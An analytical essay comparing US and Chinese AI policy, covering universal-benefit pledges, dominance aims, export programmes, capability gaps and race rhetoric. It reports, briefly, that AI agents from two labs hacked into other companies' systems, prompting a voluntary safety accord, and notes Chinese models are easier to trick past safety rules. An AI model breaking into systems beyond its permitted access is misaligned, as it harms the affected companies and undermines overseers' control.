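But the same documents can also be read as serving commercial aims. Under AI Plus, officials are to develop "internationally influential" open-source projects. In CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, the aim is a "globally leading" open ecosystem that contributes "Chinese solutions". Sun described DeepSeek's giving away its R1 model as a commercial bet that also suited the state. When computing power is scarce, a company may do better by giving its model away and competing on efficiency. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* treats openness as China's comparative advantage, since Chinese models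 are cheaper and need less computing power. According to the article, the US government promotes open models for much the same reason.

The Kenyan clinic benefits from its model whether DeepSeek released it out of kindness or to win developers from its competitors. The motive matters more for whether the releases continue. A company that gives models away because it is behind may stop when it catches up, and Chorzempa noted that nothing in the Five-Year Plan prevents firms such as Alibaba from closing theirs. If Chinese companies kept releasing their best models after taking the lead, the case that they release them as a public good would be much stronger. Open release also carries safety risks. Chan told Congress that tests had found Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safety rules, and a developer cannot recall a flawed model once people have downloaded it.

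### One aim at home, another abroad

Since 2025 Chinese leaders have presented the national and universal aims to their own officials as parts of one programme. Xi put both in one speech, and the State Council gave both to the same ministries. The Five-Year Plan has a chapter named after the community with a shared future for mankind, and its section on AI Plus includes setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization. The universal language is therefore part of domestic policy as well as diplomacy. It tends to come last, after chips and targets, although Helen Toner of CSET was struck that Xi's summary gave it a whole paragraph.

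China describes its AI plans more selectively to foreign governments. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative discusses equal rights but omits the country's plan to be first by 2030. Just Security noted that the July 2025 global action plan came out through the Shanghai conference and has less direct force in Chinese policy than the White House's plan has in American policy. DigiChina's editor observed in 2018 that official media often give less detail about sessions like Xi's in English than in Chinese.

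However, Beijing states the national aim openly. Two days after the 2017 plan came out, a vice minister described it in Xinhua's English-language article *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) as a step towards making China "a global leader in science and technology".

Officials have written little about what they would do if the two aims conflicted. One clue is that the global action plan supports the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology. Beijing decides what is sensitive, and the export controls it proposed in October 2026 are an early indication of what it would include.

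## How does US policy combine global benefit with dominance?

Since 2025, American leaders have said more bluntly than Chinese leaders that they want to lead in AI. The US sought a lead before then, and several administrations that did so also endorsed texts about AI benefiting everyone. The documents only partly support the popular account that Joe Biden wanted AI to serve the world and that Donald Trump, in his second term, wants it to serve America.

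### Both kinds of language from the start

Trump signed the first US executive order on AI in February 2019. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), describes the order as recognising the "paramount importance of American AI leadership" to the country's economic and national security. In the order, Trump also sought to open foreign markets to American AI companies and keep critical technology away from "strategic competitors", which in practice meant mainly China.

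Three months later his administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The first is that AI should benefit "people and the planet" through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. Michael Kratsios, who later rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations, spoke for the administration when the OECD adopted the principles in Paris. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. The United States and China had thus agreed on a general text about beneficial AI four years before the Bletchley summit, and Trump's officials had accepted some of the wording that reportedly put them off at the Paris summit in 2025.

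Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission urged the United States to win the AI competition with China and to stay at least two generations ahead of it in chips. It also wanted the country to advance science "for the benefit of all humanity", and presented all these aims as parts of one programme.

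Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. In a September 2022 speech, he said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. He was talking about hardware more than AI models, but the models depend on the hardware. A government that wants the largest possible lead, rather than a lead of two generations, never reaches a point where it can relax. Its rival also gains little by slowing down, because the leader means to keep pulling away. Three weeks after the speech, the administration imposed broad controls on chip sales to China.

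### Biden at the UN and at home

In his executive order of October 2023, Biden wanted the government to promote AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors", and to help ensure that AI "benefits the whole world". American leadership was also one of the order's aims, according to the summary in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

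The Biden administration backed its language about AI benefiting everyone with diplomacy and a little money. It led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024. That September, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced at the UN that the State Department and eight American technology companies would together commit more than $100 million to AI access, skills and data in developing countries. That was more than most governments have committed to support such pledges, but a tiny fraction of what the same companies were spending on data centres.

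A month later Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI*. According to AGORA's summary, it directed the government to lead in developing safe AI, use AI to strengthen national security and foster global governance of AI. His officials seem to have thought these aims supported one another, because a country that built the best systems would have the most influence over the rules, and sensible rules would make other countries trust those systems more.

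As Just Security explains, much of the Biden administration's policy on chip exports rested on a presumption that AI might soon reach a point of rapid self-improvement, when a small lead could quickly become a very large one. People who believed this could happily share medical software with the whole world and still want to keep the most capable systems, and the chips needed to train them, from China.

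### Whose flourishing?

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain American dominance "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Dominance is the means, and of the three ends, only human flourishing could plainly extend to foreigners. Trump did not specify whose flourishing he meant, though the preceding passage of the order refers to "a brighter future for all Americans".

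Six months later, officials repeated the three goals and this time said who would benefit. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* quotes them as saying that their new plan would bring "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security for the American people". A national strategy normally addresses the nation's own citizens, so this wording is weaker evidence of selfishness than it may look. China's 2017 plan also moves from humanity's development to the nation's rejuvenation within a paragraph. But with the added words, the most famous American phrase linking dominance to humanity lost much of its universal meaning.

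Kratsios, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wrote the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In a statement at the front of the plan, Trump calls it "a national security imperative" to "achieve and maintain" unchallenged technological dominance. This is explicitly a strategy for dominance, and it is easier to interpret than the Chinese plans.

Trump wrote of dominance again in later orders. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). A month later, in an order seeking a single national policy on AI, he predicted that AI leadership would promote American "dominance across many domains" (White House, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*,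 2025).

### Selling the whole stack

The administration's main offer to other countries is American technology. On the day the administration published the Action Plan, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the "full stack", a package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. According to the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), he wanted American technologies, standards and governance models "adopted worldwide" and other countries to depend less on technology from "our adversaries".

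Under the programme, groups of companies propose a package for a country or region. They describe who would build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they want. The Commerce Department consults the State, Defense and Energy departments and Kratsios's office before choosing. Agencies can then support the winners with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk.

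The order's examples of AI applications include education, health care and agriculture, which poorer countries ask for at the United Nations. A clinic or farm could gain a lot from such a package. But the order does not require the companies to show that buyers would benefit, or to give them ownership of any part of the system. It also makes the secretary of state responsible for helping partner countries create regulations "conducive to the deployment of American AI systems".

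Government help with sales was new. Biden's administration had largely left companies to promote their own products, as Just Security notes. Trump's administration intends to favour countries that join what it calls "America's AI alliance" and align their export controls with Washington's. This condition suggests that it wants to use AI's benefits to recruit allies, since simply spreading those benefits would not require it. China's plan to match buyers with suppliers through the World AI Cooperation Organization raises a similar suspicion, although Beijing has announced no comparable requirement to restrict trade with the United States.

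Kratsios presents the American offer as a way for countries to become more independent. In February 2026 his delegation to New Delhi promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" and rejected global governance in the name of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that he called the United States the prospective "global partner of choice" and linked open models to sovereignty and privacy. He has a point about open models, but a country that rents a full stack from American companies has much less control.

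### Prosperity for the partners

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a non-binding supply-chain framework covering chips, minerals and energy. Its founding declaration envisions AI-powered prosperity "across partner nations" and addresses "non-market practices", according to Evertiq's *US launches Pax Silica initiative to secure global AI supply chains* (2026). American officials usually use the latter phrase about Chinese subsidies. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) more directly describes the framework's purpose as reducing dependence on China.

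At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains neither the word "humanity" nor the word "China". The signatories hope for "mutual prosperity" and an AI future that "serves our peoples", so the intended beneficiaries are a wider group than in the Action Plan but still consist of the members. The signatories intend to expand access to computing power, without giving an amount, and to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

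The State Department has funded the initiative, but for a narrower purpose than sharing AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, it expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that verifies and speeds up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports. The money comes from a fund Congress created under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support the chip industry.

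Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, lists the usual criticisms of the initiative: it is non-binding, lacks focus, centers on the United States, and excludes Canada and Mexico. He still thinks it is better placed than similar groupings. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's essay *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) credits AI with achieving "what decades of diplomacy could not", because Israel and Qatar joined the initiative within 48 hours of each other. Both countries had good reason to join because they wanted access to American technology, but their joining falls well short of peace between them.

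Pax Silica has not yet forced every country to choose a side. Kazakhstan joined it in June 2026 and three weeks later signed the treaty for China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If more countries manage to belong to both, competition between the US and Chinese offers may help them more than either offer alone.

### Safety comes back as security

Trump's 2025 plan gives AI safety a lower priority than before and does not use the phrase, but it still includes government testing for the dangers that AI might pose in hacking and in biological and nuclear weapons. Just Security judged these testing plans more detailed than the equivalent Chinese proposals.

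In May 2026 Trump put off signing an order on AI oversight because he was concerned about the policy, but he signed a similar one less than two weeks later, as O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called the order of 2 June the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The process for deciding which models qualify is classified, and the order rules out compulsory licences.

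According to Trump's order, quoted by Geo News (2026), advanced AI can "make our Nation stronger" but also raises national security concerns. Biden had mentioned the whole world when he asked for safety tests, while Trump justified his version by the needs of the United States. Either test would protect a person in Brazil equally well, as long as somebody acted when a model failed it.

Three days later Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum with his own. The new memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI, gives the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons and proposes a reserve of AI specialists from private companies. A month earlier the Pentagon had arranged for eight leading AI companies to supply its classified networks. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), this made the American military the "premier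 AI-enabled fighting force".

The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. This bears on whose wishes a powerful AI will follow. A company that has promised to build AI for humanity's benefit may want to refuse certain military or surveillance work, but if it refuses too often, it loses its contract and the government can still buy from another company.

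### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, since Trump told federal agencies the same day to use that name for the technology. He called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

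The companies agreed to ensure their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Independent auditors would check whether the systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the idea was to give "the American people and our customers confidence", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start".

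On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that everything remains voluntary.

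The accord is more concrete than the New Delhi Declaration, which is meant to benefit all humanity. It names six companies and sets them deadlines, and anyone can check in January whether they have hired their auditors. If it works, it will also protect people outside the United States, because an AI that escapes its testing environment can attack a computer in any country. A common minimum standard might reassure each company that a careless American competitor will not overtake it, but it offers no such reassurance about Chinese companies, none of which signed.

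The hacking incidents and voters seem to have created the pressure for the accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump chose audits and continued to support a rapid expansion of data centres.

### What changed in 2025, and what stayed

| | Biden, 2021–2025 | Trump, since 2025 |
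|---|---|---|
| Aim | "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies | "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance |
| Who should benefit | "the whole world" | Mainly Americans, then partners |
| International rules | Led a UN resolution and supported global governance | Rejects global governance, accepts some texts about growth |
| Safety | Roughly equal in rank to opportunity | Lower priority, with some revival as security in 2026 |
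| AI for other countries | Aid, with sales left to companies | Government-backed sales of full packages |
| Leading China | Yes | Yes |

Washington has clearly changed its tone and how it treats international bodies such as the UN, but it still endorses joint texts. The administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and in September 2026 it hosted a G20 meeting in North Carolina that produced *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), about what AI can do for factories, small firms and economic growth. The administration will sign texts about prosperity with other countries if they contain little about rules.

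As safety became a lower priority, Trump removed Biden's requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Sixteen months later, he introduced a voluntary arrangement for officials to access models before release. This may give them a closer look at the models than the reporting requirement did, but companies can decline to take part.

Both Trump's first administration and Biden's aimed to stay ahead of China. Trump's had this aim in 2019, when it also endorsed principles that AI should benefit people and the planet. Biden's set no upper limit on the lead it wanted in chips. If Biden's policy had been fully universalist, we would expect him to have accepted a smaller lead over China at some point for everyone's benefit. His record on advanced chips suggests he did not, since he tightened export controls about two weeks before his government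 signed the Bletchley Declaration.

The popular account is therefore right that the two presidents differed on rules, safety and whom they mentioned, but wrong that they differed on the goal. Biden also pursued a lead, but he offered more aid and was more willing to negotiate, which has some value to a poor country whatever the motive. An official in Beijing would have seen less difference between the two presidents.

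### Could American leadership serve everyone?

Both administrations could defend themselves by arguing that an American lead is the best way to benefit everyone. This argument depends on four claims: that some country will lead in AI and being ahead will matter a great deal; that the world would be better off with the United States ahead than with China; that American companies would spread the benefits by selling their products; and that a country with a comfortable lead could take the time to be careful.

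In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Froman, head of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, questioned whether being ahead matters. Sacks estimated in 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and Froman asked what the winner would do in those months that would put it in a completely different position. He also suspected that the two countries might be heading for different finish lines, since China was concentrating on factories and robots.

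The best answer to him is the one Biden's officials had in mind, that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. But this answer makes the rest of the argument less persuasive abroad, because a more decisive lead gives other countries more to fear from whoever holds it.

The comparison with China is the most persuasive part of the argument for many people outside both countries. Americans can vote their government out, sue it and criticise it in the press, and a company can usually refuse to work for it. Chinese developers must check that their models agree with "core socialist values", and the models refuse to answer questions about the Tiananmen massacre. The American government also puts political pressure on AI developers by using its purchasing power against what it calls ideological bias, but nobody goes to prison for releasing a model that breaks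 its rules.

Those protections belong mainly to Americans, though. A Kenyan cannot vote in a US election, and Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy within hours of his inauguration without consulting anyone abroad. Many people in other countries might reasonably prefer an American lead to a Chinese one and still not expect the United States to put their interests first.

American leads in technology have benefited the rest of the world before. The United States built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its armed forces and then let the whole world use the signal for free. Farmers, airlines and taxi drivers everywhere have gained from it. Yet these benefits did not remove the fear of depending on another country. The European Union and China each spent billions on their own satellite navigation systems, partly because the US military controlled GPS and could restrict it.

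Unlike GPS, which is free to use, American AI exports go to customers who pay, and the US government chooses which countries may buy the best chips. Several contributors to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the American and Chinese plans, thought this would lose the United States support. Kenton Thibaut found that the Action Plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles. Iria Puyosa expected developing countries to hesitate to depend further on a power that seemed unwilling to consider their needs. Trisha Ray thought the administration undervalued the influence the United States had gained by setting the agenda in international bodies.

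Foreign users can also lose access to American models. In July 2026 Cameron Kerry, who wrote the Brookings briefing with Tanner and colleagues, argued that the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had badly damaged its hopes of exporting American AI. A hospital abroad that relies on an American model has to consider whether a dispute in Washington could affect its patients.

The claim that a country with a large lead can be more careful is the only argument for a lead that gives everyone, including the Chinese, a reason to want some country well ahead. A country two years ahead could delay a dangerous model without being overtaken. But neither administration has published the size of lead at which it would slow down, and Sullivan's formula rules out such a number. American companies also race each other, so a national lead does not give any one of them time to spare. The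 safety measures of 2026 followed accidents and public alarm, not a decision that the country was far enough ahead.

Chinese officials could make the same argument for China, and to some extent they do. Each government would find its own version convincing. To persuade others, a leading country would have to give up some freedom in advance, for example by guaranteeing that customers could keep using a system whatever happened to their relations with Washington. The 2025 export order offers no such guarantee. Like most executive orders, it ends with a statement that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

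## Are the United States and China racing?

Two governments are in an AI race only if both want to lead and each is hurrying out of fear of the other. A ranking of models or chips can show which country is ahead, but not why either is hurrying.

The United States and China compete in several areas. Their companies are trying to build the most capable model, their industries and public services are trying to put AI to use, and their armed forces want AI that would help them win a war. A pledge to share AI's benefits might ease one of these contests without affecting the others.

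### Months behind, but how many?

American companies have led in model capability for as long as governments have been making the pledges. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag in 2026 depend a good deal on who is measuring. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

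CAISI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. On CAISI's published scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which makes the American model's odds roughly 12 times better. The gap varied between tests. The two models scored 100% and 97% on one mathematics competition, but 78% and 44% on a private test of rewriting software in a different programming language.

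CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, so its estimate should be treated with caution. But the estimate is probably better than DeepSeek's, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and developers could not have trained their models on the private ones.

Over the summer China seemed to be catching up. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But British and American government testers found the model significantly weaker at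 hacking than the latest frontier models, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had reached a record low of around 3%.

Then the gap seemed to open again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came 12th. In December, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng pointed out that Artificial Analysis had made the index harder at the end of October, and that the Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. He still thought the new version was fairer because it gives more weight to long and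 difficult work.

When both countries' models score near the top of an easy test, percentages make the gap between them look smaller than it is. Months are a better unit, although the gap in months varies with release dates. Most careful estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months, close to Epoch AI's average since 2023. Both countries' models have improved greatly over that period. GPT-4, the world's best model in early 2023, scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scores about 145.

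### Chips and money

The American lead in computing power is much larger. According to UN News (2026), the UN's scientific panel estimated that the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. These shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so they may describe early 2025 better than the summer of 2026. They also cover only machines that researchers know about, and count them by location, so China's share leaves out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. If that pace continued, the leading machine of late 2026 is about 16 times as powerful as the leading one at the time of the Bletchley summit.

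Spending is just as lopsided. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, up from combined capital spending of about $150 billion in 2023, although neither total is purely for AI.

China's government has a new $138 billion venture capital fund, but the money is meant to last 20 years and also covers other technologies. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, guessed that a few American technology companies probably have more free cash than the Chinese government could gather for AI.

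China has caught up most in the number of models. Stanford University's AI Index counted 61 notable models from the United States and 15 from China in 2023. The UN panel's figures for 2025, summarised by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, are 59 and 35. The definition of "notable" may have changed between the two counts, but probably not by enough to explain why only China's count more than doubled.

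| Measure | 2023 | Most recent |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag behind the best US model | Average of 7 months for 2023–2025, range 4 to 14 | About 8 months in April 2026 (CAISI); possibly up to 9 in November (Ahmed) |
| Notable models in the year | US 61, China 15 | US 59, China 35 in 2025 |
| Capital spending by four US companies | About $150 billion | $650 billion planned for 2026 (Chan) |

AI development therefore accelerated as the pledges multiplied. China produced more strong models, American companies spent more than four times as much, and the gap between the two countries' best models stayed at several months. Some of this would have happened with only one AI power, because the technology was improving and investors expected profits.

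### Robots and weapons

China is stronger at putting AI into physical things. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many of these robots use little AI, but the factories give Chinese companies parts, customers and data for more advanced robots. Chan reported that the Chinese company Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. He expects American companies to stay ahead in software and Chinese companies to innovate faster in robotics.

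The contest to use AI widely hardly fits the definition of a race, since both countries can succeed at it. Their AI industries also rely on each other. Many American developers build on Chinese models, which Edelman estimates can cost about 5% as much as American ones, and Chan noted that many Chinese developers love using Anthropic's Claude.

Military competition fits the definition of a race much better. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, said it was meant to overcome China's advantage in "mass", its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. China's armed forces were by then preparing for "intelligent warfare". The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. China does not publish a comparable figure, so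 outsiders cannot tell which country is spending more.

Edelman's main worry about military AI was that a misunderstanding could turn into a war. He imagined a downed plane and an anti-aircraft system that had "some AI layered in", with nobody able to explain what had happened and little time to talk. Such an accident is more likely if forces deploy unreliable systems early because they fear the other side will deploy first. The summit declarations and UN resolutions could do little to reduce this risk because they don't cover military AI.

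### Do they want the same prize?

Senior American officials often describe a contest that only one country can win. When reporters asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading China and that whoever wins the race "wins" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has spoken of an "AI arms race" that the country must not lose. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compares the rivalry to both the nuclear arms race and the space race.

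Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the belief that the winner takes all to three ideas that spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Anyone who accepts all three ideas has good reason to hurry.

Other analysts think the two countries want different things. Chan, who had told Congress that Beijing is not aiming for AGI, later called China's leaders "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". According to Edelman, American laboratories pursue the prize while China pursues the application. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) draws a similar conclusion from a meeting in Tokyo, where a Chinese AI expert described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to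 make products they could sell. Kulacki did not name the expert, and one person's account is weak evidence about a whole industry. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) also contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

These analysts are probably right about what Beijing emphasises, but a country can also join a race to protect itself. Even a Chinese government that cares mainly about factories would have to worry if an American AI could break into its computer networks. American officials react to what Chinese models can do, and Moonshot designed Kimi K3 for the kind of long, complex tasks that American laboratories also pursue.

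The best evidence of a race is therefore about motives. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials and concluded that "every risk was calculated to keep China from beating us". That fits the definition almost exactly. The clearest case in China is the rush to make advanced chips at home, which Chan attributes largely to American restrictions. China's leaders are reacting to the United States in this case, but more from fear of losing their chip supply than from fear of reaching AGI second.

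Commercial rivalry explains much of the remaining hurry. Chan noted that American laboratories are racing one another to AGI, and that this race is driving their huge spending on data centres. OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

### Talking a race into existence

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge separated the dangers of race rhetoric from the dangers of a real race and of somebody winning it. They wrote that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners and make cooperation harder, even if nobody had been racing before. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, also says that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes safety measures and dialogue less likely.

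Ó hÉigeartaigh took a stronger position in 2025, arguing in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". He wrote that almost nobody outside the West was promoting the stronger forms of this story, and that many of the people who promoted them stood to gain from the investment and light regulation the story helped to justify.

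Edelman partly disagrees. He too thinks American officials often use the race to justify policies they already wanted, but he sees it as "more baked into the dynamic in China", where it is a political and economic imperative. China's national plans partly support his view, since in 2017 the cabinet wrote about seizing the initiative from major developed countries. But the plans also support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because they don't include reaching AGI first and using it to dominate the world.

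The two countries could also have begun racing after people started saying they were. Edelman wondered whether American restrictions had strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing, who might not otherwise have won support for such an expensive chip programme, though he added that we may never know. Paraná (2026) argued in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* that if each side assumes any restraint will let the other move ahead, speeding up becomes the rational choice for both, even though neither wanted it. His article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine with an interest in criticising American talk of a race, but the argument applies equally to China.

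*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) examines the anti-Chinese racial language in some talk of an AI arms race. Such language does harm, and it may be hard to take back when a government later wants to negotiate.

### What researchers have measured

Few experiments have tested whether talk of an AI race changes people's minds. The most relevant was part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a nationalist message, some a warning from Elon Musk about catastrophic war, and some a similar warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. A control group read nothing more.

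Everyone then rated how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The Musk warning reduced support for military investment, but the nationalist message and the appeal to common humanity had no clear effect. This is the closest thing to a direct test of universal wording, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a decade of official speeches, because the participants were Americans who read one short text before ChatGPT existed.

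A much smaller experiment, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked 42 members of an online group how likely various acts of US-China cooperation were. About half of them first imagined a crisis in which China had made an AI breakthrough. The tentative result was that imagining a crisis may make people expect more cooperation, but a sample of 42 volunteers from one forum cannot establish that.

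Researchers have also studied official language directly:

- *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is a thematic analysis of the US "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. It identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the understandings that participants shared, and finds that industry representatives invoked it frequently.
- Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents. They found considerable overlap in the risks that worried both countries, such as unreliable and opaque systems.
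- *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) is a count of themes in European, American and Chinese texts. In the American ones, a strong focus on international technological cooperation sits beside national security and export controls.

No published study appears to have tested whether governments that endorse more benefit-for-all pledges later use less competitive language at home. Testing this would be fairly simple, since the texts are public and dated.

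### Does universal wording compete with race talk?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that people might replace the story of a race with one in which AI is a shared priority for the good of the whole world. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, described how leading laboratories moved the other way, from announcing benefits for all of humanity to presenting AI as a contest that one country must lose.

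Governments mostly describe AI both as a race and as something that should benefit everyone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, but only to the extent that democracies could keep their lead over China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused people who talk this way of fear-mongering and "vicious competition". Chen reported that he called for the development of AI "for good and for all", a phrase both countries had endorsed at Bletchley. Guo was using the idea that AI should benefit everyone to argue against a race, as the people who came up with that idea intended. But he used it to reject an American proposal for staying ahead, and he did not offer to slow down Chinese AI.

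Officials can easily combine talk of a race with pledges that AI should benefit everyone, because the pledges describe who should benefit in the end, not what to do now. An official who believes the countries are racing has a reason to hurry, and can agree with the pledges without slowing down. The pledges would be a stronger alternative to the race framing if they included instructions for what to do when the other country pulls ahead.

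The public may accept such instructions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries including China, asked people to choose between ways of regulating AI. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The researchers did not ask whether people would still want such regulation if it meant letting a rival country take the lead, which is the choice American and Chinese leaders believe they face.

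## When can an unenforced pledge change what rivals do?

Governments gave up almost nothing to make their AI pledges, and no court can punish them for breaking one. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can sometimes be believed, but that talking does not always lead people to the best outcome available. In their example, a job applicant would be miserable in a post too hard for her, so she has good reason to be honest about her ability and the employer can believe her. If she wanted the better-paid post whatever her ability, the employer could learn nothing from what she said.

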